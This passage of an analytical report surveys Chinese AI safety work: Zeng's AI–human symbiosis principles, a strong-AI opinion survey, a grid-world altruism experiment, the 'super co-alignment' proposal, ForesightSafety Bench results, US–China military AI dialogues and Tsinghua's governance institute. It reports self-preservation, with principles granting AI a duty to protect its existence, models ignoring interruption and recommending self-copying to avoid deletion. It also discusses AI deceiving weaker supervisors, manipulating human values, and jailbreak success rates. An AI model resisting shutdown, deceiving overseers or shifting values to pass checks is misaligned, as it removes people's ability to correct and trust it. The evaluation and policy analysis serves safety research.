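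| Subject | Duties of AGI and superintelligence | Duties of people |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Do not harm people or stand by while they come to harm | Do not threaten the survival of AI as a group for human benefit, except in the face of an extreme existential risk |
| Privacy | Get explicit consent before using private information | Respect AI's privacy while it poses no actual challenge to human safety |
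| Survival | Protect their own existence without endangering others, unless they break the law and a legal decision goes against them | Check and verify the AI that they create |
| Law | Obey laws and other constraints | Write laws that suit the new kinds of member |
| Empathy | Match or surpass people | Treat other life as they would want it to treat them |

A tool has no such claims, so the owner of a faulty machine can open, change or switch it off without giving a reason. In a symbiotic society, switching off a living AI would be more like taking a life, and looking inside it might be an invasion of privacy. The duty to respect privacy has an exception for dangerous systems, but people might need to look inside a system to find out whether it is dangerous.

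In one of his slides, Zeng still calls for "meaningful and sufficient" human control of AI. The principles apply only to systems at or above the human level, and AI below that level remains a tool. Zeng and the other drafters do not explain who would decide that a system had come alive, or by what test. A company might keep inspectors out by claiming that its model was alive, or avoid obligations to the model by denying it.

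Zeng often supports symbiosis with an analogy. He asked the Yenching audience whether people who worry about what a superintelligence might do to them have ever thought of protecting ants. He believes AI will learn from how people treat weaker creatures. This is a good reason to behave better, but it gives people little protection if a superintelligence learns something else.

Other Chinese scholars have made similar proposals. In *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Xia, a scholar at Beijing Normal University, argues for moving from "value alignment" to a "value symbiosis" based on mutual benefit and mutual recognition.

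### The survey on strong AI

Before the Center for Long-term AI published its principles, its researchers and their colleagues at CASIA asked people in China about strong AI. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports the results, using "strong AI" to cover both AGI and superintelligence.

The survey had 13 questions and was open online from 18 May to 14 July 2021. The researchers advertised it on the messaging service WeChat, among other places. They received 1,049 responses and kept 1,032. About 29% of the participants worked in AI research or development, 27% in other natural sciences, 5% in the humanities and social sciences, and 38% in other occupations. The participants included 63 experts with honours from BAAI or one of three Chinese professional societies. Huang Tiejun, BAAI's dean, helped the researchers reach these organisations.

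| Answered yes | All participants | Experts with honours |
|---|---|---|
| Can people achieve strong AI? | Over 76% of those working in AI; similar in other fields | 80.7% |
| Should people develop it? | 77.1% | 79.0% |
| Does it pose an existential risk to humanity? | 68.4% | 72.1% |
| Are people willing to live in harmony with it? | About 69% | 75.8% |
| Can it live in harmony with people? | About 69% | 69.4% |

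Together, the second and third answers mean that at least 45% of participants thought strong AI threatened humanity's existence and that people should develop it anyway, if everyone answered both questions. Many expected large gains in productivity and convenience. When asked to describe the risks in their own words, participants most often mentioned problems that would follow from losing control of strong AI. Support for developing it was lowest among scholars in the humanities and social sciences, at 63.6%, but only about 55 of them took part.

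The most popular date for achieving strong AI was 2050, followed by "after 2120". Since 89% chose a date, most of the others presumably thought strong AI would never be achieved. Zeng and Sun suggest that Chinese participants expected it somewhat later than experts in a foreign survey, but the comparison is unreliable because "after 2120" has no upper limit. The experts with honours also estimated which animal an autonomous AI could match by 2030. About 21% chose the fruit fly, 16% the rat and 5% a human.

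These answers date from before ChatGPT, so they are a useful record of opinion at a time when few people discussed AGI. They do not represent Chinese opinion in general, because the participants volunteered and many heard about the survey through the researchers' contacts. Participants who answered yes on existential risk could also have meant anything from a remote possibility to near certainty. Zeng and Sun nevertheless point out that preventing the development of strong AI would go against the majority in their survey, and they recommend early research on its risks instead.

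### Smashing the vat

One of the group's experiments on altruism is based on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) turned the story into a computer simulation on a seven-by-five grid in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*.

A simulated agent has to reach a goal. At each step it can move in four directions, smash every vat next to it or do nothing. It receives 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 for every step, which gives it a reason to hurry. It gets no extra reward or penalty for breaking a vat or rescuing someone from one. If the agent enters a vat, it stays there until the end of the round, which gives it experience of being trapped.

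The agent chooses its actions with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The network is small, with three layers that detect patterns in the grid and two that use those patterns to produce six estimates, one for each action.

Tong and colleagues then added what they call imagination. The agent imagines *N* worlds that work exactly like the real one but have random rewards between 0 and 1. For each world *i*, it learns *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*), an estimate of the total reward it could get after taking action *a* in situation *s*. Because the rewards are random, the average estimate over many worlds roughly measures how many futures are still open to the agent. An agent stuck in a vat has few, so its estimates are low.

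The first use of these values is to discourage damage. The agent compares each action with doing nothing (∅), and counts only the losses:

*P*(*s*, *a*) = (1/*N*) Σ |min(0, *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅))|

The second use is empathy. The agent puts itself in the other person's position, *s*ₒ, and uses its own experience to estimate how the action would change that person's prospects:

*E*(*s*, *a*) = (1/*N*) Σ [*Qᵢ*(*s*ₒ, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*ₒ, ∅)]

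The reward for training combines both terms with the points from the game, *R*:

*R*ₜₒₜₐₗ = (*R* − α*P* + β*E*) / ((α + β)/2)

α and β are the weights on avoiding damage and on helping, respectively. Smashing any vat adds to *P*, and smashing an empty one helps nobody. If someone is trapped inside, smashing the vat gives them more future options, so *E* rises by more than *P*.

| Layout | Measure | Game points only | With both added terms |
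|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, nobody trapped | Vats left intact | 3.8% | 99.2% |
| Basic, person trapped | People rescued | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Person trapped off to the side | People rescued | 0% | 99.8% |
| C-shaped, nobody trapped | Vats left intact | 49.9% | 66.6% |
| C-shaped, person trapped | People rescued | 0.3% | 99.5% |
| Rescue that requires a detour | People rescued | 3.5% | 99.7% |

The second row shows how easily selfish behaviour can look like altruism. The ordinary agent rescued nearly everyone in that layout, but only because breaking the vat gave it a shortcut. When the vat was off to the side, the agent rescued nobody. An earlier method, Empathy DQN, did better than the ordinary agent but also tended to fail when a rescue required a detour.

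The results on damage are less impressive. Tong and colleagues credit their agent with avoiding needless damage in all six layouts, but in the C-shaped layout with nobody trapped, a third of the vats still broke on average. The damage term mattered when nobody was trapped, but the agent did about as well without it when someone was.

The method also worked with a brain-inspired network in place of the ordinary one. Tong and colleagues count this as a strength, since other researchers can use the method with many kinds of network. But it means the experiment doesn't support the idea that machines must resemble brains to behave altruistically.

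The agent can see the whole grid and never has to risk its own safety. The trapped person never moves, and a rescue lowers the agent's score by only a few hundredths of a point. The method also treats whatever would be bad for the agent as bad for the other person. That is reasonable for someone stuck in a vat, but not for a patient who refuses a treatment that most people would want. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the setting is too simple and that their method does not depend on the agent understanding human morality.

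### Whether imitated empathy makes a machine safe

A machine can work out what people feel without caring about them, as con artists do. The vat experiment is a simple example, because the agent helps only if the designers give β a positive value. If β were negative, the same calculation would reward the agent for making the trapped person worse off.

Zeng and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that an AI with a strong theory of mind could use it to deceive and manipulate people and hide its intentions, and they cite evidence that language models can already create false beliefs in others. They therefore also want AI to have affective empathy, so that another's suffering would be bad for the machine itself.

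Some evidence supports the distinction. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), other researchers studied simple simulated agents that tried to keep their internal states in balance, as an animal regulates its energy. The agents shared food reliably only when the researchers linked their states so that one agent's need also disturbed the other, and not when they could merely see that a partner was in need.

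But the researchers made the link in that experiment, and the agents could not remove it. An AI that could rewrite itself might remove it, and Zeng asks in his slides what would happen if a self-evolving AI changed its goals or deceived people without their noticing. Even lasting empathy could lead to harm. Parents sometimes lie to their children or overrule them out of love, and a superintelligence that felt sorry for people might treat them the same way.

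Zeng's main reply is that empathy should be combined with outside supervision and rules that the machine may not break.

### The 2025 proposal on co-alignment

Zeng and colleagues call this combination "super co-alignment". They developed it partly in response to "weak-to-strong generalisation", a method in which a weaker AI model supervises the training of a stronger one. In earlier experiments, supervision by a model at the level of GPT-2 brought out much of the ability of the much stronger GPT-4. Zeng and colleagues doubt that this would work with a superintelligence, which might deceive its weaker supervisor or see no reason to keep learning from it.

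Their proposal has an external and an internal part. In the external part, people make the final decision, and some limits, such as protecting human safety, are absolute. Automated tests check for cases where the system's values differ from people's, and interpretability tools help developers find the cause and correct it. The internal part is the self-awareness and empathy that Zeng's theory calls for, which would let the system understand why a rule exists and apply it in situations nobody had foreseen. The external rules would help in moral dilemmas, where the system's own sense of justice might not match what people want.

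Zeng and colleagues see no reason why a superintelligence would keep to conventional human values, and expect it to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. They therefore want co-alignment, in which people and AI repeatedly adjust to each other and design shared values together. They admit that this would not guarantee harmony, and that a failure on either side would mean failure overall.

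The proposal has two serious problems. The first is that Zeng and colleagues rely on human supervision to catch an empathetic system that deceives, but they also argue that people will be unable to supervise a superintelligence well, so supervision would be weakest when people needed it most. They propose building in empathy early, while people can still check the results. The second problem is that this would help only if the empathy survived as the system grew more capable, which nobody has tested so far. The paper contains no experiments of its own and refers to small ones like the vat study.

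The other problem comes from letting human values change. If an AI helps to shape the values by which people judge it, it can pass the test by changing those values. If a persuasive system convinced most people that switching it off would be wrong, that might be moral progress, like the ending of slavery, or it might be manipulation. Zeng and colleagues cite research on training AI to follow human moral progress, but they offer no way to distinguish moral progress from manipulation.

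### What Beijing-AISI's tests found

Beijing-AISI's evaluations test how existing language models behave and do not depend on Zeng's theory of the self. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares 22 Chinese and American models on 94 kinds of risk, sorted into three tiers. The first covers familiar harms, such as help with crime or breaches of privacy, and the behaviour of AI agents. The second covers robots, scientific research, social behaviour, the environment and catastrophic risks. The third covers eight areas of use, such as health care and finance.

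For most tests, the score is the percentage of cases in which a model gave an unsafe answer or took an unsafe action. In some tests, Tong and colleagues also used five "jailbreak" methods, which disguise a request to get around a model's restrictions. There were too many answers for people to grade, so another AI model did much of the grading. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the tests for environmental and catastrophic risks.

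| Model | Ignoring interruption | Robot safety | Social behaviour | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.0% | 69.4% | 22.0% | 12.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0% | 64.5% | 37.3% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 9.0% | 40.6% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 100% | 58.2% | 64.1% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.0% | 58.7% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 100% | 65.5% | 60.7% | 36.7% |
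| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 17.0% | 68.2% | 63.4% | 67.5% |

Tong and colleagues rank the Claude models, from the American company Anthropic, safest overall, but no model did well on everything. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest failure rates for social behaviour and catastrophic risks, but the highest failure rate of all 22 models on 3,403 scenarios about controlling robots. GPT-5.2 did best on the robot scenarios and was among the worst at stopping when told to.

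They also found that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version tuned for long reasoning, was easier to misuse than the standard DeepSeek-V3.2. Under jailbreak attacks, it produced harmful content in 45.3% of cases, compared with 9.6% for the standard model. They suggest that training for reasoning can weaken safety. However, Speciale scored as safer than the standard model on catastrophic risk, so any such effect is not general.

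The interruption test is one of the more original parts, because Tong and colleagues found no standard test of whether an agent stops when a person intervenes in a long task. They interpret the failures as "goal fixation", which may be right, but a score of exactly 100% could also mean that a model misread the test's format. In two cases, the most closely related model scored much lower (51% for Gemini 3 Flash and 33% for the standard DeepSeek model).

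The test is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 principles on symbiosis. Beijing-AISI counts resistance to shutdown as a sign of catastrophic risk, while the Center for Long-term AI wants future living AI to protect its own existence. The two positions are compatible only if everyone agrees on which systems are alive.

Some other results are hard to interpret. Tong and colleagues tested "scalable oversight", the supervision of work too difficult for people to check easily, with a set of hard science questions. GPT-4o failed 98% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B, an older Chinese model, failed only 20% of the time. A wrong answer may show that a model lacks the knowledge, not that it is misleading its supervisor.

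The tests on scientific research produced another odd result. With ordinary prompts, nearly all the models failed about a quarter of the time, but under jailbreak attacks, Claude Haiku 4.5's failure rate fell from 24.8% to 1.6%. Tong and colleagues suggest that ordinary scientific questions can accidentally act as jailbreaks. It seems at least as likely that the judge counted some normal scientific answers as harmful, and that Claude Haiku 4.5, a cautious model, refused more often when it detected signs of an attack.

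The tests of catastrophic risk use questions about imagined situations. They can show that a model recommends copying itself to another computer to avoid deletion, but not that it could do so or would try. The group's own tests of social behaviour have only 140 cases across seven types, so a few answers can change a model's score considerably. Beijing-AISI has released the benchmark publicly, so other laboratories can repeat the tests with a different judge.

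## Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and military AI

The World Internet Conference's 2026 report does not cover military AI. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has worked on the subject since 2019, mainly through unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Participants believe these talks helped lead to a 2024 statement in which the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The timing is consistent with this, but there is little direct evidence for it.

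### Fu Ying and the centre

Tsinghua established the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank, on 7 November 2018. Its founding chair, Fu Ying, had been a vice foreign minister, ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and Britain, and chair of the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature. She later helped build CnAISDA, the national AI safety network. CISS is a university body, but the foreign, science and finance ministries commission research from it, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

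Fu, who came to AI as a diplomat, discussed it on a panel in Beijing in November 2019 with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity*, Fu (2019) called very advanced AI a distant prospect but said AI already outdid people at some specific tasks. In the Chinese text of her remarks, she argues that the United States and China must first decide whether to work together to protect the world from the technology's risks or use it to weaken each other. The United States and the Soviet Union had accepted limits only after crises that threatened to destroy humanity, and she asked whether the world needed a still bigger crisis this time.

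A year later she made more specific proposals about weapons. She thought governments were unlikely to agree on a total ban on autonomous weapons that find and kill people, and that military use of AI was "all but inevitable". She wanted countries to apply existing international law to such weapons and limit the damage from their strikes. She also wanted them to prohibit decision aids that ignore responsibility or risk, and to set standards for collecting and labelling the data used to train military systems.

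The official demand that AI be "safe/secure and controllable" underlies these proposals. China-US Focus reported that when an interviewer asked Fu in 2025 how Chinese people see the risks of AI, she pointed to the 2017 plan's emphasis on this demand. The phrase is difficult to use as a rule between rivals, because a missile can be fully controllable by its commander and still be unsafe for the country it targets.

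### How the talks with Brookings worked

The talks grew out of a session on AI at Tsinghua's World Peace Forum in July 2019, after which people from Brookings approached Fu. The first round took place in Beijing that October, the second in Munich in February 2020 and the third online in October 2020. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, a charity founded by Andrew Forrest, paid for the talks.

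Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks at Brookings, gave his reasons in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). He feared that each country would see the other investing in military AI, assume the worst and invest more, until they drifted into a war neither wanted. He also thought that nuclear norms had begun between two rivals and then spread, and that AI norms might do the same.

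John Allen, a retired Marine general and then president of Brookings, led the early rounds with Fu. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, later headed the American team. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) names 17 people on the Chinese team, including two retired senior colonels who had worked at the National Defense University, a professor of military law and a specialist in how people work with computers. The team also had a few important members who "prefer not to be identified".

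The two sides kept their findings confidential until December 2020. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how it understood the technology, and Meserole thought the most useful were those about how AI fails. If American officers believe their Chinese counterparts don't understand these failures, they may expect China to deploy unsafe systems quickly, and may cut corners themselves to keep up. Chinese officers may reason the same way about the Americans. The memos gave each team evidence that the other knew about the problem.

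### Targets, data and human control

The teams first asked whether some targets or regions should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons, according to Fu and Allen's *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020). Fu's *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* gives nuclear power plants and large dams as examples of targets the project wanted to protect.

The teams also asked whether armies should avoid using certain kinds of data to train weapons, and whether countries should promise not to corrupt each other's training data. An attacker who altered a data set could cause a system to mistake a civilian building for a military one. Such an attack would harm civilians, even if it was meant to disable an enemy's weapons.

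The Chinese team proposed grading weapons by five levels of autonomy: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. Governments could then attach stricter conditions to the higher levels. They would still have to agree on where each level begins and how to grade a weapon such as a drone that flies itself but waits for a person's order to fire.

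Both teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, especially the principles of distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires armed forces to tell military targets from civilians, and proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. The teams also agreed that such weapons need "appropriate human oversight or control". This wording is easy to accept because it covers both an officer who approves every shot and one who only watches a screen.

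Disagreements over words like these led the teams to compile a glossary. By February 2023, CISS had proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and CISS counted 25 on which the teams had reached a "joint interpretation". At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed the first six, which included "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared the definitions that their governments had already published, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, and did not try to write common ones. The two institutions released their first glossaries that August, and each had published three reports on terminology by June 2026.

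Dong Ting, a CISS researcher who joined the terminology group in 2023, said that for some terms, such as "meaningful human control", the group wanted to understand each side's reasons rather than force a consensus. This approach makes the glossary more useful for avoiding misunderstandings than for judging whether someone has broken a promise.

The teams also differed over AGI. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant who studies cybersecurity, doubted that current methods would lead to it, though Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director, described a fierce debate on the question within China. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thought leaders' beliefs about AGI were the more urgent question. A government that thinks its system has reached general intelligence may let that system make strategic decisions, even if the belief is wrong.

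### A strike by mistake

Schneider wrote many of the scenarios the teams discussed. The early ones were short hypotheticals, including one about the accidental use of an AI-enabled conventional weapon. In later games, Chinese and American participants sat on the same teams and tried to stop an AI-enabled mistake from escalating during a conventional war. Schneider did not specify which country had made the mistake, so nobody had to defend their own side.

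*Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, by Melanie Sisson of the American team, identifies four phases in a crisis such as one in which an armed drone patrolling disputed waters mistakes a fishing boat for a naval vessel and sinks it. Kahl, Xiao and CISS researcher Sun Chenghao replied to her in the same publication.

The first phase, initiation, is the cause. The drone's model may have made an error, which engineers may or may not be able to explain, or something in the environment may have distorted its sensors. A government may also have ordered the attack, or an officer may have launched it without permission. The second phase is the action, when the drone fires, and the third is its effect, the deaths of the crew. In the fourth phase, the response, the crew's government decides what to do. It can see that the boat was sunk but not why. If it retaliates with its own AI-enabled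 weapons, another error could occur.

The participants have suggested provisions that together give an idea of what a working rule would need. These are more detailed than a promise to keep weapons "under human control", which would settle little here.

| What the rule must settle | Difficulty in this case | Participants' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who may fire | The drone may choose its own target | A person must approve any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters, such as shadowing at sea (Kahl) |
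| What counts as approval | The operator may have had two seconds to press a button | Proof that the operator had a real opportunity to intervene (Sun) |
| What counts as an accident | The drone's owner has a reason to call any attack accidental | Shared definitions of accidental and intentional destruction (Kahl) |
| What to report at once | The cause is unknown, and the other side may retaliate | The time, what was affected, confidence about who was responsible, signs of deception and steps to contain the problem (Qi) |
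| What records to keep | An error in a model may leave no visible trace | Logs that sort errors by type and effect (Sun) |

Qi Haotian, a Peking University scholar on the Chinese team, wants officials to use the emergency channel only to find out whether a fault is real, local or spreading, and to leave the question of blame for later. Dong makes a similar case for delay, citing the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. One message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took the Americans nearly 12 hours to receive and decode, and the two governments set up a direct line the next year. The line gave leaders time to avoid irreversible decisions, though it resolved none of their main disputes.

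Compliance would be much harder to check than with nuclear arms. Kahl points out that an observer cannot easily tell a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't, and that the same software may run on civilian and military networks. An inspector who examined the software closely enough to be sure might also learn how to defeat it. Kahl therefore recommends starting with steps that need little inspection, such as giving notice of exercises with drone swarms and exchanging the principles each military uses to test its systems.

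The governments would also have to choose which accidents to deal with first. The usual formula is:

risk = probability × seriousness

Sisson notes that there is no accepted way to estimate the probability of an AI-powered military crisis. Governments could instead count the foreseeable scenarios for each type of system, or start with the systems closest to deployment. The first method misses unforeseen scenarios, and the second depends on forecasts of technical progress. Sun prefers to start with systems that are nearly ready while watching for sudden advances in others. This seems sensible because it gives officials something definite to negotiate about.

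### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Shortly before the first official US-China talks on AI in May 2024, Brookings reported that its experts and those of CISS agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the same principle at a meeting in Lima that November. Kahl said they were "proud" of the presidents' endorsement. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits the five years of talks with laying the groundwork for the agreement.

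The idea predated the talks, at least in Washington. Zhu Rongsheng, a CISS researcher, wrote in a December 2021 report that on 25 September 2019 Jack Shanahan, the general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, had publicly promised human control of nuclear launches. The first round of talks with Brookings took place the following month. Zhu also wrote that scholars' proposals for regulating military AI generally included a ban on its use in nuclear weapons, and cited a forum of Chinese and American experts at Tsinghua that month.

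The American government therefore cannot have got the principle from the talks. The talks may have made Chinese officials more comfortable with stating it jointly, or shown both governments that agreement was possible. The evidence for either effect is mostly the order of events and the participants' own accounts. Kahl's experience at the Pentagon and CISS's work for Chinese ministries show that ideas could have reached officials, but do not establish that they did.

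It is also unclear whether CISS influenced China's position paper on military AI, which the country's disarmament ambassador presented at a UN weapons conference on 13 December 2021. The paper called for restraint and human control, as Fu had a year earlier, but Chinese diplomats could have arrived at such general principles without CISS. Qi asserts that unofficial talks have had "tangible policy impact" but gives no example.

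The Lima statement also leaves much of the danger in place. Qi explains that AI can be used at many points in a nuclear system before anyone decides to launch, such as to interpret satellite images or recommend a response. A president could keep the final decision and still base it on a false warning. AI could also help one country find the other's nuclear forces. The weaker country might then fear losing them in a first strike and feel pressure to use them early.

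Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. He suggests that the two countries go through these systems step by step and agree which uses are unacceptable. Kahl has proposed adding a promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. Even which systems count as "nuclear" is unclear, because some bombers, missiles and satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Zhu complained in 2021 that the US Air Force was adding AI to the B-2, which can carry nuclear bombs, while American officials promised restraint.

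### Talks that bind nobody

No army has to follow any of this work. Allen acknowledged in 2020 that the shared conclusions were the experts' own and not necessarily their governments'. The retired officers on the Chinese team cannot commit the People's Liberation Army to anything, and Kahl no longer speaks for the Pentagon.

David Edelman, an American participant and former official, answered this objection in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He said officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion, and unofficial experts can test ideas that governments can still deny or ignore. Xiao has similarly argued that scholars should do preparatory work while governments are not ready to discuss military AI directly.

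This is a good defence of the talks as a source of ideas, but a less convincing case that they prepare governments to negotiate. The Brookings talks had been running for more than four years when American and Chinese officials held their only formal meeting on AI under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. Yet Ryan Hass, another American participant in the talks, called the official meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. Xiao also admits that political tension limited what the experts achieved, and that each new round of sanctions made the discussions harder.

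The dialogue nevertheless continued, with the teams having met 11 times by January 2025 and 14 times by June 2026. Xiao and Edelman appeared together at a UN conference in Geneva that summer. Xiao wrote in 2026 that unofficial US-China talks now also covered loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. CISS runs a similar dialogue between China and Europe with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss-based mediation organisation.

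Official contact was much less regular. President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI. But in September, Xiao (2026) pointed out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two governments had gone more than two years without such a dialogue. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a permanent channel with regular meetings and a narrow agenda, modelled on an existing arrangement under which the American and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea.

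## Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and the national safety network

Tsinghua University approved the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) in April 2020, during the early rounds of CISS's talks with Brookings. While CISS studied weapons and war, I-AIIG studied the broader question of how countries should govern AI together, including who should make the rules and how poorer countries could share in the technology. From 2023, its leaders also became prominent in warning that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They helped launch CnAISDA in February 2025 to represent China among the world's AI safety institutes, though the network has had no visible staff or budget of its own.

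### The institute, its forum and the UN hub

The institute's dean is Xue Lan, who also chairs the national expert committee. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, chairs its academic committee. Yao was born in Shanghai, grew up in Taiwan, studied in the United States and later took Chinese citizenship, according to Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*. Fu Ying of CISS was honorary dean by the end of 2020.

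I-AIIG says it researches the theory and policy of global AI governance and aims to give "intellectual support" to China's part in that work. Its foreign partners, including Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and two UN agencies, are therefore working with an institute that openly wants to help the Chinese government. Some of its research is closer to public administration. One paper I-AIIG lists found that citizens contact public bodies less when AI answers them, and that systems that learn reduce contact more than systems that follow fixed rules.

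I-AIIG held its first International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum on 18 and 19 December 2020, with the UN Development Programme as its partner. Tsinghua University (2020) reported that the speakers included officials from the science, foreign and industry ministries, the head of the International Telecommunication Union, and Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. About 70 guests took part, and more than 200 people joined online. A year later I-AIIG counted 3 million views of the livestream, which measures publicity rather than influence. The forum has continued since, and in November 2025 it met at the University of Melbourne.

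I-AIIG's connection to the UN became more formal in April 2026, when the United Nations University (UNU), the UN's academic arm, opened a hub for ethical and responsible AI at the institute. Liang Zheng, I-AIIG's vice dean, coordinates the hub with Jaimee Stuart of UNU's institute in Macau. According to *United Nations University and Tsinghua University launch the UNU Hub* (2026), they plan joint studies of AI risk, a dual master's degree and training for policymakers. The hub gives I-AIIG a way to reach officials in poorer countries, whom the yearly forum reaches only briefly.

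### Who should do which part of the work

Xue explained the institute's main idea in detail in *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* (2026), an essay on the state of global AI governance. He thinks the existing approaches each lack something. The UN has legitimacy, but it is short of resources and its procedures may be too slow for AI. The international AI summits can set an agenda but bind nobody. Companies that regulate themselves can adapt quickly, but the public cannot hold them to account.

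He would therefore have the UN focus on helping countries build their abilities. Standards organisations and national research institutes would handle technical standards and the mutual recognition of safety tests, so that one country need not repeat another's tests. Great powers would settle the most sensitive matters between themselves or in small groups.

This arrangement needs what Xue calls "interface rules". Suppose a standards organisation agrees on a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, and a Chinese institute runs it on a Chinese model. Someone must then decide whether a UN body or a British regulator will accept the result. If China and the United States agree to warn each other about dangerous models, other countries need a way to join. Xue argues that without such rules the division of labour would only make governance more fragmented. He is probably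 right, but he raises these questions without answering them.

Xue hopes part of the answer will come from the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded in Shanghai in July 2026. The 29 founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Xue wants the organisation to start with mutual recognition of safety tests and large training programmes based on open models. The training programmes suit these members well, but mutual recognition of tests on the most capable models would achieve much less without the United States. Xue leaves American participation to direct talks.

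The essay is also political. Xue praises Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech on AI at length and accuses "technologically leading countries" of using the language of governance to disguise a blockade, but he does not apply the same scrutiny to China. His technical complaint is easier to check. He says countries test frontier models by different methods and have no agreed way to compare the results, so the same model can look safe under one system and unsafe under another.

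### Agile rules and access for poorer countries

I-AIIG's second theme is what Xue calls "agile governance", which is also one of the national committee's 2019 principles. He explained it to the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, in an exchange that I-AIIG published as *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). He said that regulators should act quickly, accept that a rule will have gaps and update it later. Officials and companies should identify risks together instead of playing "cat and mouse". The state should avoid heavy punishment where a nudge would work, unless the public interest is clearly in danger.

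Xue told Sanders that China had learned by doing. By his account, it wrote general principles first, then laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity, and then narrower rules for particular technologies, such as the 2023 measures on generative AI. But the Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, two years before the national committee issued its principles. In *Agile Governance*, a June 2026 podcast interview, Kuo asked Xue whether the 2021 crackdown on Chinese technology companies was a failure of the model or a different kind of agility.

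Catastrophic risk is a more serious difficulty. Correcting a rule later works if society can recover from the harm in the meantime. Officials can amend a rule on misleading chatbots after it fails, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once its developer has released it for public download. Xue partly accepts this. In a July 2026 interview with People's Daily, translated by Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, he said that advance preparation was essential for AI and that past experience would not be enough.

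He has also argued that rules both restrain a technology and help people use it. In a speech translated in Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, he compared today's language models with the engines of early cars. Cars changed society only after governments built roads and introduced driving licences and traffic lights, and banks and insurers began to serve drivers. AI systems that read medical scans have a similar problem, because hospitals still need to know who is responsible for a mistake. Xue used the comparison to question the belief that better models will automatically bring growth.

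The third theme is access, which I-AIIG addressed in its November 2025 report, *Advancing Inclusive Global AI Development through Jointly Built and Shared AI Infrastructure*. Xue worries that a few countries and companies own most of the computing power, data and talent, and that models trained mainly on English will define other cultures for them. His remedy relies heavily on China's open models, which other countries can download and adapt to their own languages. He acknowledges that Chinese companies would gain too, since they could build the infrastructure abroad and learn from new uses.

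The institute's aims conflict here. An open model makes an Ethiopian developer less dependent on foreign suppliers, but criminals can also obtain copies that no company can monitor or withdraw. Xue calls for both open access and strict safety, and his 2026 essay has no rule for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.

### From Oxford to London

Concern about such dangers had spread among leading Chinese scientists by 2023. In May that year, several Chinese academics and business leaders signed an international statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, the founding dean of Tsinghua AIR, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety with the Western computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Participants at the first meeting, in Oxford, called for coordinated global work on safety research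 and governance to prevent "unacceptable risks to humanity". They met again in Beijing and Venice in 2024, in Shanghai in 2025 and in London in April 2026.

Yao's concern predated the dialogues, which gave him and his colleagues a regular place to develop it with foreign scientists. Xue signed two of the first three statements, according to Singer and colleagues. In a 2024 article in the journal Science, he and Yao joined Bengio and others in warning that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems.

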